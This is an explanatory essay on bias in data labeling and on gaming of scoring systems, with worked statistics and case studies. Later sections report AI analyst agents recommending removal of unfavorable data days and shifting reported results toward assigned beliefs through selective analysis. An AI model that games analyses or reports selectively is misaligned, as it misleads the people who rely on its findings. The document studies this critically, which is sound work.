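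In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues also found little effect of the labeler's group alone. They recruited 98 labelers, divided equally among seven ethnic categories and between men and women. Each labeler estimated the income of the people in 14 portraits, on a scale from low to high, and rated their warmth, competence, status and competitiveness.

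Labelers from different ethnic groups gave similar income estimates overall (*p* = 0.49), and neither the labeler's sex nor the sex of the person in the portrait had a significant effect. The ethnicity of the person in the portrait had a large effect, and the gaps between portraits of different ethnic groups depended partly on the labeler's ethnicity (an interaction). Haliburton and colleagues chose not to test which groups favored which, so the interaction can't guide decisions about which labelers to hire.

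They also report that income estimates correlated at 0.77 with ratings of status, and conclude that stereotypes affect the labels. But the same person gave both ratings of the same face, and "high status" and "high income" are nearly the same judgment. Nobody knew the true incomes either, so the study can't measure error. It does clearly show that labelers rely on appearance when a task gives them no other information, so a developer who asks people to guess income from a photograph will collect stereotypes.

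In fact-checking, the verdicts of professional fact-checkers serve as an approximate reference standard. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues first examined existing data in which 200 online workers had judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. They converted all the verdicts to −1 for false, 0 for in between and 1 for true. Compared with the professional verdicts, workers overestimated truthfulness by 0.32 on average. Republicans and workers who called themselves very conservative overestimated it the most.

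Workers also tended to be slightly more generous to statements that fit their own politics, which made them more accurate about the other side. Suppose a worker rates every statement 0.3 too high, then adds 0.2 for his own party and subtracts 0.2 for its rival. His ratings end up 0.5 too high for his own party but only 0.1 too high for the rival. Removing his bias against the rival would raise the error for the rival to 0.3 unless someone also corrected his general credulity.

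This first analysis only suggested hypotheses, so Draws and colleagues then registered their predictions and collected new judgments. They again found that workers tended to rate statements as truer than they were, and that trust in science, liking for the speaker and overconfidence could all affect labels. These findings are still correlations between workers' measured traits and their errors. A worker may like a politician because he finds her statements convincing, rather than the reverse. Showing the same statement under different politicians' names would test whether liking the speaker changes the label.

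### Reviewing labels that AI suggests

Many labelers now accept or correct labels proposed by a model, so they may have preconceptions about the model as well as the item. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves so that they could control the errors, and experts had already established the right answers.

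Beck and colleagues randomized three features of the task. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. Half had to supply the right figure when they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. Half could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

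The first three suggestions were meant to create a belief about the AI, but they made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either already held firm opinions or judged each table afresh. Some may also have failed to notice that the early suggestions were wrong. The bonus didn't help either. Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other characteristics. The extra work evidently discouraged corrections, but it didn't clearly make the labels worse.

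Attitudes toward AI were more clearly related to performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more favorable views were less accurate and accepted more of the wrong suggestions, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. This held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Demographic patterns were mixed. For instance, men were more accurate, and workers aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger ones.

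Asking about attitudes a week before the labeling avoids one weakness of the toxicity study, since the labels can't have influenced the answers. But nobody assigned the attitudes at random. Skeptics might know more about how AI fails, or might be fussier in general, and either would explain the result even if the attitude itself had no effect. The one belief that Beck and colleagues tried to manipulate had no effect.

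Skeptics' advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a skeptic accepts 25% of wrong suggestions and rejects 15% of correct ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% and rejects 10%. If four suggestions in seven are wrong, as in the experiment, the skeptic is right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If only one in 20 is wrong, the enthusiast is right about 88% of the time and the skeptic about 84%. With these rates, the two are equally accurate when a quarter of the suggestions are wrong. A company with a good model might therefore get worse labels by hiring skeptics.

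Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when labelers started from a machine's suggestions than when they worked alone. Suggestions therefore turn random errors into a shared bias, which agreement between labelers can't reveal. Knowledge mattered more than any of the randomized treatments. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the labeling rules to recognize.

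### Preference data and machine labelers

A labeler who chooses between two chatbot replies has even more freedom than one who checks a figure, because there is often no correct answer. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. Labelers may be rewarding agreement with their own opinions, but a labeler might also pick a reply he disagrees with because he thinks it will please the user. To isolate the effect of labelers' beliefs, researchers would need to record their opinions in advance and then show them pairs of replies that differ only in their conclusion.

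If belief does affect the choice, a politically balanced group of labelers won't fully correct it. A common model of such choices makes the probability of picking reply A over reply B

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)),

where *d* is how much better A seems to the labeler. Suppose the forum's chatbot has drafted two explanations for removing a comment. The accurate one defends the forum's rule and is better by 1 unit, so labelers with no opinion of the rule pick it 73% of the time. Suppose also that agreeing with a labeler is worth 1.5 units. For supporters of the rule, *d* is 2.5 and they pick the accurate draft 92% of the time. For opponents it is −0.5 and they pick it 38% of the time. An even mix of the two picks it 65% of the time, which is still below 73%. If four labelers in five oppose the rule, the figure is 49%, and the preference data no longer favor the accurate draft at all.

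When researchers repeated the party-name experiment with language models instead of human coders, the names changed the models' labels too. Germani and Spitale (2025) found that models also judge the same text differently when the prompt names a different author. Party names can affect a model's labels without any party loyalty, because the model learns to associate the names with positions from its training text and applies that association when a name appears in the prompt.

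Such effects are at least easier to measure in a model than in a person. Someone who sees the same statement twice under different names will probably remember it, so experiments on people compare averages across many statements. A model can label each statement under every name in separate conversations. The forum could run all 10,000 comments twice with the party names swapped and count how many labels change. If none did, the names themselves would not be affecting the labels, but the model could still be reacting to the party, because slogans and slang can reveal it without a name.

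### What has been tried against preconceptions

Hiding the source has the best support, since every comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors also tests this remedy. It works only if the item doesn't reveal the source. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which blinded assessors had found out the treatment, for example because an X-ray showed ceramic material from the experimental procedure. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, of which 18 used ratings by an assessor or clinician. All 18 reported that the assessors were blinded, but five did not explain how they maintained the blinding.

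The forum could check for such leaks by asking labelers to guess the author's party after they label a comment. If half of the comments come from each party and the guesses are right about half the time, hiding the name has worked. If the guesses are right 80% of the time, labelers can usually still tell the author's party. Even perfect blinding wouldn't remove a belief about the content, such as the view that a complaint about white history month is reasonable. It also wouldn't help with a portrait, because labelers have to see the face that prompts the stereotype in order to label it.

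Another approach is to remind labelers that their opinions may influence them. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju studied reminders with online workers who judged statements on debated topics. Haliburton and colleagues cite their study for the finding that even highly experienced labelers fail to produce unbiased labels. The task is difficult because labelers must correct for an influence they may not notice. Reminders can also make them overcorrect. A labeler who worries that he is unfair to Orange supporters may start excusing real abuse, and without a reference standard the staff would see only that his labels had changed.

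The checklist by Draws and colleagues is for task designers. They adapted it from one that Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote for business decisions. It has 12 questions, each about a different bias. One is whether labelers could be overly influenced by preconceived notions of the items. A designer who answers "yes" to a question can measure the bias, change the task, or describe the problem in the dataset's documentation. For example, to measure whether people favor things they like, Draws and colleagues suggest asking labelers how much they like each item and comparing their answers with their labels. This evidence is correlational, so it has the weaknesses already described.

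Draws and colleagues applied the checklist to a labeling task of their own and to studies from three years of a crowdsourcing conference. They concluded that cognitive biases could affect the vast majority of those studies and that researchers rarely considered them. These findings are a good reason to want a checklist, but they don't show that this one improves labels. Testing that would require giving the checklist to a random half of a group of teams and comparing the accuracy of the two halves' labels. A checklist that flags nearly every task also gives little help in deciding which tasks need expensive changes.

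Hiring a more varied group of labelers, a common suggestion, helps when their leanings are opposed. Haliburton and colleagues point out that it won't remove stereotypes most of society holds. It is also hard to know which kind of variety is needed. In the experiment on AI suggestions, attitudes toward AI predicted accuracy better than demographics did, yet few teams would think to recruit labelers by attitude. Beck and colleagues recommend measuring the relevant attitudes where possible and otherwise recruiting a large, demographically varied group.

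The remaining approach accepts biased labels and tries to correct them afterward. Gemalmaz and Yin developed a method that estimates each labeler's leaning while combining the labels. In a simple version of the idea, the score that labeler *k* gives comment *i* is

*L*ᵢₖ = *t*ᵢ + *b*ₖ*s*ᵢ + noise.

Here *t*ᵢ is the comment's true abuse score, *s*ᵢ is 1 for an Orange author and 0 for a Blue one, and *b*ₖ is the labeler's extra severity toward Orange supporters. If three labelers score the same comments, and the third agrees with the others on comments by Blue authors but scores those by Orange authors 3 points higher, a program can detect his leaning and subtract it. In a majority vote, the other two would often outvote him, but the model can correct his labels and still use them.

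The calculation can't detect a leaning that all three labelers share. Suppose their true leanings are 1, 1 and 4 points. The labels would be the same if the leanings were 0, 0 and 3 and every Orange comment were 1 point more abusive than it is. In general, adding any amount to every *b*ₖ and subtracting it from the true score of every Orange comment leaves all the labels unchanged, so no number of labels can show which values are right. The program has to make an assumption, such as that the leanings average zero. That assumption fails in the case that matters most, when nearly everyone holds the same preconception.

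The forum could use a reference standard to estimate the leaning that its labelers share about Orange supporters. Haliburton and colleagues note that corrections of this kind typically require knowing the truth, which may be unclear or may not exist for social judgments. The forum could approximate the standard by having a panel score a few hundred comments without names or obvious party slogans, then comparing the panel's scores with those of labelers who could see the author's party.

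## What it means to adjust a system toward a preferred outcome

Better labels would give the forum a better classifier, but moderators could still misuse it. The moderator from the earlier example could bring back a favorite member's comment by raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. Whether she is gaming the system depends on her reason for the change, not on the kind of change or how accurate the new result is.

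### What a user can change

A user has six main ways to move a result, and each of them also has honest uses.

| What the moderator changes | How she could rescue the comment | An honest reason for the same kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Repost it without its last line | The last line was a pasting error |
| Threshold | Raise it from 0.7 to 0.8 | The software hides too many harmless comments |
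| Settings | Switch the thread to a lenient mode | The thread is about swearing in novels |
| Wording of a request | Ask the chatbot "Why is this comment acceptable?" instead of "Is it acceptable?" | The chatbot misunderstood the first question |
| Choice among repeated runs | Ask five times and keep the answer she likes | Four of the answers broke off halfway |
| Feedback | Click "wrong" | The comment really is harmless |

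These changes differ in scope. Reposting affects one comment. Raising the threshold restores every comment that scores between 0.7 and 0.8, including some by people the moderator doesn't know. Clicking "wrong" may change nothing until the developers retrain the classifier, and then it can affect the scores of future comments.

### Overrides, strategic behavior and Goodhart's law

The moderator could also override the software by restoring the comment herself and noting that she disagrees. This may be just as unfair as raising the threshold, but the forum's records will contain both the score and her decision, so her colleagues can count how often she overrides the software and for whom. If she games the system instead, the comment looks like one that the software accepted.

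The people a system scores can change their behavior too, which computer scientists study under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school admitted students on that basis, parents could buy many books and leave them unread.

Hardt and colleagues model such situations as a game in which the school publishes its rule and each family then decides whether to buy more books. Admission is worth +1 to a family and rejection −1, so a family will pay anything less than 2 to get in. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. A family with 61 books needs 39 more, which cost 1.95, so it buys them. A family with 60 would have to pay 2, so it doesn't. A school that foresees this can demand 139 books,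 which only families that started with at least 100 will reach. But a family with exactly 100 must then buy 39 useless books to get a place it already deserved.

Hardt and colleagues call the parents' behavior "gaming", but the parents change facts about themselves, while the moderator changes how a system treats someone else. The parents also have fewer options. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can usually affect an algorithm's decision about them only through its input data, which they can seldom falsify directly, so they have to change the behavior behind the data. The two situations overlap when people score themselves, as when a student rewords his own essay until an AI detector classifies it as human-written.

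Strategic changes can be good. Students, for example, can raise their grades by studying as well as by cheating, as Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) point out in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. People may also misjudge which features matter most. In a user study, the researchers found that participants tended to underestimate the most important feature in a scoring rule and overestimate the least important one.

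Cofone and Strandburg call a rule gameable if people can improve their chances without changing their underlying qualifications. This definition separates cheating from studying, but it doesn't separate the moderator's good reasons for raising the threshold from her bad ones, because raising it never makes a comment less abusive.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The law describes what happens to a measure, such as the number of books once parents learn that it counts, whereas gaming describes why a person made a particular change. A moderator who adjusts a forum's classifier to rescue a friend's comment is gaming even if nobody is aiming at a measure. And if the forum paid moderators for a low number of complaints, they could ruin that measure by hiding the complaint form, without changing the classifier.

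Legitimate tuning is harder to separate from gaming, because both can involve the same change. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarizes Malte Ziewitz's research on British consultants who help websites rank higher in search results. Some cases are fairly clear. In 2011, Google lowered JCPenney's rankings because the retailer had got irrelevant pages to link to its site. Other cases are less clear, and Kozlowska asks whether websites may trade links but not pay for them. Ziewitz would drop the simple idea of "gaming the system" because it divides users into good and bad. That is a fair objection to using the word as an accusation, but it has less force against a definition based on the cause of a single change, because an honest person can make such a change without noticing why.

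### A test for gaming

One test is whether the user would have made the same change if the result had been the opposite. The moderator is tuning the software if she would also have raised the threshold to restore a comment by someone she dislikes, and gaming it if she would have left the threshold alone.

A doctor uses software that scores, from 0 to 100, how urgently each patient needs a specialist. She thinks one patient is sicker than his score of 55 suggests, so she searches his record, finds a wrong test result and corrects it. His score rises to 65. It would be negligent not to make the correction. But she doesn't search the record when a score already seems high enough, so she would miss an error that made a score too high. By the test she is gaming, which is harder to accept in this case because everything she entered is correct.

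The harm from selective checking appears over many patients. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 50 have scores that are 10 points too low and another 50 have scores that are 10 points too high. The errors cancel, so the average score is right. If doctors correct only the scores that are too low, they halve the number of wrong scores but leave the average half a point too high. Every remaining error now moves a patient up the waiting list, ahead of people whose scores are correct. Each correction is right, but the doctors' rule for when to check biases the records.

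Scientists face the same problem. Edge's short physics essay *Blind Analysis* describes how researchers trust a measurement that fits their prediction but look for mistakes in one that doesn't, so they find errors only in results they didn't predict. In *Fooling Ourselves*, Nuzzo (2015) calls this asymmetric attention.

However, some extra checking of surprising results is reasonable. A score of 5 for a patient in intensive care is more likely to be a typing error than a score of 85. A fair version of the test therefore compares how carefully someone checks two equally surprising results, one welcome and one unwelcome. A doctor passes if they check implausibly high scores as carefully as implausibly low ones.

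One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. A hospital might decide that overlooking a sick patient is worse than seeing a healthy one too early, and tell its doctors to check only low scores. A doctor who follows this rule is not gaming, because the hospital chose it in advance for all patients and can allow for the upward bias it causes. She would be gaming if she applied the rule only to patients she liked.

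The meaning of "the other way" depends on which result the researcher prefers. A researcher who wants any publishable finding may welcome positive and negative effects equally, and keep adjusting the analysis only when he finds nothing. He would pass a test that compared positive with negative effects, so the test has to compare a finding with no finding.

The test's main weakness is that nobody can observe what the user would have done in the other case, and she may not know herself. Physicists get around this by hiding the result. *Blind Analyses*, a physics lecture, describes how Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in the early 1930s. His formula required the exact value of an angle in his apparatus. He used a rough value of 340 degrees until he had finished the analysis, and only then measured and entered the true angle. Until then, he couldn't tell whether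 a correction moved the answer toward the one he wanted. He warned that it is "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value".

Physicists now often have a computer shift the data by a hidden amount. The doctor could get a similar effect by checking the entries before the software displays the score, and the forum could choose its threshold using comments without names. Persuading people to do this is difficult. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want other fields to adopt blind analysis, note that researchers need an incentive to use a method that may make desirable results harder to get.

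### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Someone who tries often enough can get a welcome result without changing any single try. Suppose a company offers the forum a new version of the classifier, and the staff compare it with the old one separately in 14 sections, such as gardening and politics. The two versions are in fact equally good, but each comparison has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If the comparisons are independent,

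*P*(at least one false finding) = 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

A staff member who reports only the sections with a difference thus has about even odds of having something to report. Nuzzo describes a journalist and a filmmaker who did this on purpose to "prove" that chocolate helps people lose weight. They took 18 measurements from 15 people, a few of whom had eaten extra chocolate, and reported only the three that were statistically significant. With 18 independent measurements, the chance of at least one false finding is 60%.

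A researcher can also make many tries at a single question by analyzing the same data in different ways. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015), in *Many hands make tight work*, gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A researcher who wanted either answer could have kept trying methods until he got it.

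People can also inflate a score by choosing which result to keep. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to rate a job applicant he likes, and the ratings vary randomly around 70 with a standard deviation of 5. If he asks several times and keeps the highest rating, the applicant appears to improve.

| Number of ratings | Average excess of the highest, in standard deviations | Average highest rating |
|---|---|---|
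| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 74.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.7 |

The middle column comes from Smith and Winkler (*The Optimizer's Curse*, 2006) and assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Ben-Haim (*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019) explains why the excess grows. The highest of ten ratings is below 75 only if all ten are. Each has an 84.1% chance of being below 75, so the chance for all ten is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%. The manager therefore gets at least one rating above 75 about 82% of the time, compared with 16% if he asks once.

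The same thing happens when the options differ in quality. Suppose the manager has several applicants rated once each, and each rating is correct on average. Call the applicant with the highest rating Alex and the one who is truly best Bo. Alex's rating is at least as high as Bo's, and his true quality is no higher than hers, so his rating exceeds his true quality by at least as much as Bo's exceeds hers. Bo's excess averages zero because her rating is correct on average, so Alex's averages zero or more. The manager should therefore expect the applicant he picks to be somewhat worse than the rating suggested, even if he has no favorite.

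Both headline figures, 51% and 1.54, assume independent tries, but repeated runs of one system usually share a model, training data and much of the prompt. If the 14 comparisons formed seven pairs that always agreed, the chance of a false finding would fall to 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. If all 14 always agreed, it would be 5%. For the ratings, if every two runs have the same correlation ρ, the average excess of the best of ten is

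1.54 × √(1 − ρ)

standard deviations. This is 1.09 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.49 at 0.9. The manager can exploit only the part of the error that differs between runs.

Like labelers, though, the runs can share a bias, for example if the chatbot overrates everyone from a famous university.

Keeping the best of several runs isn't always gaming. Someone who asks for ten versions of a birthday poem can use his favorite, because he isn't offering it as evidence of anything. Someone who uses the chosen run as a measurement should report how many he tried. If he was choosing between settings, running the chosen setting again gives an estimate that the selection hasn't inflated. Smith and Winkler instead suggest combining the estimates with prior expectations, which pulls extreme scores back toward the average. Ben-Haim asks where the user would get the probabilities this requires.

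### Points, rankings and the ESP Game

The moderator and the manager care about the result itself. Gamification in the usual sense, such as awarding points or ranking people, can produce similar behavior in people who don't. *The Games People Play*, in Communications of the ACM, warns that such rewards can displace the original goal, as when someone cares more about a 1,000-day streak in a language app than about learning Spanish.

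The ESP Game collected image labels by pairing strangers at random and showing both the same image. They couldn't communicate, and they scored when both had typed the same word, which became the image's label. Each pair had two and a half minutes for 15 images. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that at least 200,000 people had played by July 2008 and had produced over 50 million labels.

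These rules reward a player for typing what her partner will type. Suppose the image shows an oak, and her partner has a 60% chance of typing "tree" and a 10% chance of typing "oak". If every match scores 100 points and she has time for one word, "tree" earns her 60 points on average and "oak" earns 10, even if she knows that "oak" describes the image better.

Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, tested how predictable the labels had become by writing a program that played without using the images. Players saw a list of off-limits words, the labels an image already had. This list was the program's only information about the image, and it estimated the likely next label from how often words had appeared together on other images. When the off-limits words were "car" and "suv", for example, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and "truck" matched.

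In 205 test games with human partners, the program found a match for 69% of the 1,335 images. It found a match for 81% of the 1,105 images with at least one off-limits word, which implies a match for only about one in ten of the others. Nearly all of its success therefore depended on earlier labels.

The experiment shows that many labels added little information, but it doesn't show that players were deliberately guessing. Players may have entered obvious words because those come to mind first, and "tree" is a correct label for an oak. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that none of the labels were wrong. They don't report how often two human players matched, which would have helped to show how much a player gains by looking at the image.

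Google's version of the game tried to encourage specific labels by awarding between 50 and 150 points per match. Robertson and colleagues considered this range too narrow. The oak example supports them, since "oak" would have to be worth six times as many points as "tree" to be equally attractive. They proposed awarding −log₂(*p*) points for a label to which their program gives probability *p*. If the program also gave "tree" a probability of 60% and "oak" 10%, "tree" would be worth 0.7 points and "oak" 3.3. The average scores would be 0.44 and 0.33, so the gap would shrink but "tree" would still be the better choice. Robertson and colleagues left tests with real players to future work.

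In Jain and Parkes's mathematical model of the incentives, players choose how much effort to put into thinking of words and in what order to type them. If all matches are worth the same and players want to match quickly, making little effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Little effort is the best choice even if the partner makes a lot. If matches on rare words are worth more and speed doesn't matter, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium, because a player who fails to match on "oak" can still try "tree".

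The forum would create a similar incentive if it ranked labelers by how often they agreed with the majority. A labeler who thought a joke was harmless might mark it as abusive because he expected the others to. If the forum dropped the ranking, he would no longer have a reason to guess their labels, but the moderator would still want to restore her favorite member's comment.

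## Evidence that users adjust systems toward preferred outcomes

The moderator who raises the threshold leaves a record of the change but not of her reason. Researchers who look for gaming in real systems often face the same gap. They sometimes have direct evidence of a motive, because users wrote down their reason or an experimenter assigned them one. More often, they find a suspicious pattern and infer the motive by ruling out other explanations.

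### Officials and eligibility scores

One large, well-documented case involves a simple scoring rule, not AI. Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a national Census of the Poor, and a formula turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but local officials scheduled the interviews and processed the answers.

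In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined about 18 million urban records. The government gave local officials the scoring formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998 on, far more families scored just below the eligibility limit than just above it, and this gap grew in the following years.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the scores on file. This means that in most places, whoever lowered the scores had changed the answers instead of overwriting the result. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day and gave all of them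 a score of 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk.

Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the jump at 47. A calculation covering some 16 billion possible combinations of answers showed no jump there, which suggests that the formula itself doesn't produce more scores just below the limit. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained anything from a low score, showed no jump either, which counts against the explanation that a recession in 1999 made more families poor. The balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighborhoods stayed about the same, so officials probably hadn't become better at finding poor neighborhoods.

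The evidence that officials wanted votes is indirect. It fits that motive well but doesn't show what any particular official intended. Camacho and Conover found that in the six months before a mayoral election, the jump was larger in places where the previous election had been close. They found no such relationship in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, so the votes would have helped their party or their own later career.

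Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, which cost roughly 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have needed the help, so lowering their scores may have done good, though it would still be gaming.

A jump at the limit doesn't show who caused it. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found a similar jump in a national welfare program in the country of Georgia and attribute it to households, which were changing facts about themselves, like the parents who buy unread books to get a school place. The case against officials is stronger in Colombia, because households acting alone could hardly have produced 45,000 identical scores in one day.

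US immigration officers have used another scoring rule to help decide whom to detain. It could recommend detention or release until the agency removed the release recommendation for everyone, however low their risk, as Reuters reported in 2018. Unlike a favor to one family, this change was a general policy. The agency was trying to detain more people at the time, so presumably it no longer wanted to see recommendations for release.

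In 2022, Kawakami and colleagues interviewed child-welfare workers who used scores from a predictive model, which is closer to AI. The workers described how they decided when to rely on a score, for example when they had information about a family that the model lacked. Openly setting a score aside is overriding the system, so this is not evidence of gaming.

### Analysts who want a significant result

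The most direct evidence of motive comes from Meta, where an AI agent helps experimenters with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. The agent chooses which calculations to run, and ordinary code produces the numbers. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report that some experimenters asked the agent to find a favorable result. One asked whether the effect was statistically significant in any seven-day period. Another wrote that the result would become significant without a certain date, and asked for "valid reasons we can justify removing this date".

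The second experimenter hadn't asked for reasons to remove a favorable day, much like the doctor who searches for errors only when a score seems too low.

In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing unfavorable days. Daley and colleagues don't say how many sessions or what share of the total, so the case shows that such gaming happens but not how common it is. They argue that an agent makes gaming more likely because each extra comparison, which used to take an analyst's time, now takes seconds and adds another chance of a false finding.

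Researchers who have a language model label their texts can also shape the result earlier, by changing the labels that go into the analysis. Suppose the forum's staff want to show that Orange supporters are more abusive than Blue ones. They could have several models label the comments, try several wordings of the prompt, and report the combination that gives the largest difference. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, call it "LLM hacking" when such choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. (LLM stands for large language model, and the term has nothing to do with breaking into computers.)

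Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labeling tasks that already had human labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether the British Conservative Party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour's. Eighteen models, given five to seven prompts for each task, produced 13 million text labels. The researchers then checked whether each model's labels led to the same conclusions as the human labels.

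The study separates accidents from deliberate selection. The risk of an accident is the chance that a researcher who picks one reasonable combination of model and prompt will reach a wrong conclusion. Deliberate selection is feasible if at least one combination gives the wrong conclusion the researcher wants.

| Wrong conclusion | Average risk with one combination (range across the 18 models) | Share of hypotheses for which some combination produces it |
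|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | 26–33% | 94.4% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32–59% | 98.1% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4–16% | 68.3% |

The overall risk of accidentally reaching a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference. A researcher who used only the seven best models would look careful but could still produce a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real one.

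The last column measures the opportunity to get a preferred result by selecting models and prompts. Nobody in the study wanted a particular result, so the column can't be used to estimate how many researchers do this.

The comparison with human labels also has a weakness. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the study counts a disagreement, even though the evidence is almost the same. Errors were most frequent near the usual cutoff of 0.05, but they remained common far from it, so borderline cases explain only some of them.

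The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may be harder to exploit. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) used 11 combinations of prompts and settings to ask models to find AI-written text among 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, when there was presumably none. With one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, labeled 13% of the reviews as AI-written. The five models released between mid-April and late May each labeled less than 3% with every combination. This is encouraging, but it is only one task.

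### AI analysts with an assigned belief

AI agents can now carry out an entire analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the report. Researchers can therefore give many AI analysts the same data and vary only their beliefs or goals, an experiment that would be very expensive with human analysts.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three datasets, including the soccer data that 29 human teams had analyzed. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and chose its own methods. The instructions came in five versions. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as plausible, and the third described it as implausible. The fourth asked for analyses that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and the fifth encouraged the agent to keep searching until it found support.

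In nearly 5,000 runs, agents with the last version were much more likely to conclude that the hypothesis was supported than agents who had read that it was implausible. The gap was 34 percentage points in the dataset with the smallest effect and 66 in the one with the largest. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents a belief could shift the results they reported. They told the agents to analyze the data rigorously and gave each one a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and picked one to report. The effects reported by agents with pro-immigration and anti-immigration beliefs differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 for human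 research teams with opposing views on the same data. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that there was no real relationship to find, the agents' reported effects still differed in the same direction, by 0.008.

The agents' notes help explain this. Two agents with opposite assigned beliefs found almost the same result, a small negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent noted that differences between countries had probably distorted it, and adjusted for them. That adjustment is defensible, but only the agent whose belief conflicted with the result looked for a problem.

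In the first round, the two sides' results were nearly identical. The gap grew as the agents kept trying new analyses, and grew again when they chose which one to report. Bertran and colleagues may have found so little effect of belief because their agents didn't have to try 100 analyses before reporting. The two studies also measured different things, with one counting verdicts and the other comparing estimates.

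Reading the final report is a poor way to detect such selection. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40 reports, 31 won approval from most of the human experts who read them. For each report, the experts saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99 analyses. They often disagreed with one another, so their approval is not strong evidence of quality, but reports from both sides passed at similar rates.

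Both experiments assigned the motive, so they show that it can change the result. But they tested software, and a person with the same belief might search less or feel more restrained. Agents also don't always move toward the more attractive conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents wrote research papers. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them for negative results, and a review of their code and logs found no sign that they had hidden anything. Some collaborators objected that the agents had settled on a negative result too early.

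### Developers and a public ranking

Chatbot developers want a high place in public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous replies and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. Such a score is partly luck, because chance raises some versions' scores and lowers others.

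The ranking's operators replied that other developers could test models before release too, and that this testing helps companies find the version people like. They also disputed Singh and colleagues' estimate of the advantage.

The operators are right that if the versions really differ, a company should release the one people prefer, and that new votes after the release will gradually remove the luck from its score. But a company that tries 20 versions is also more likely to find one that suits this group of voters. Its rank then partly reflects how many versions it tried, which readers can't see unless the operators publish the number.

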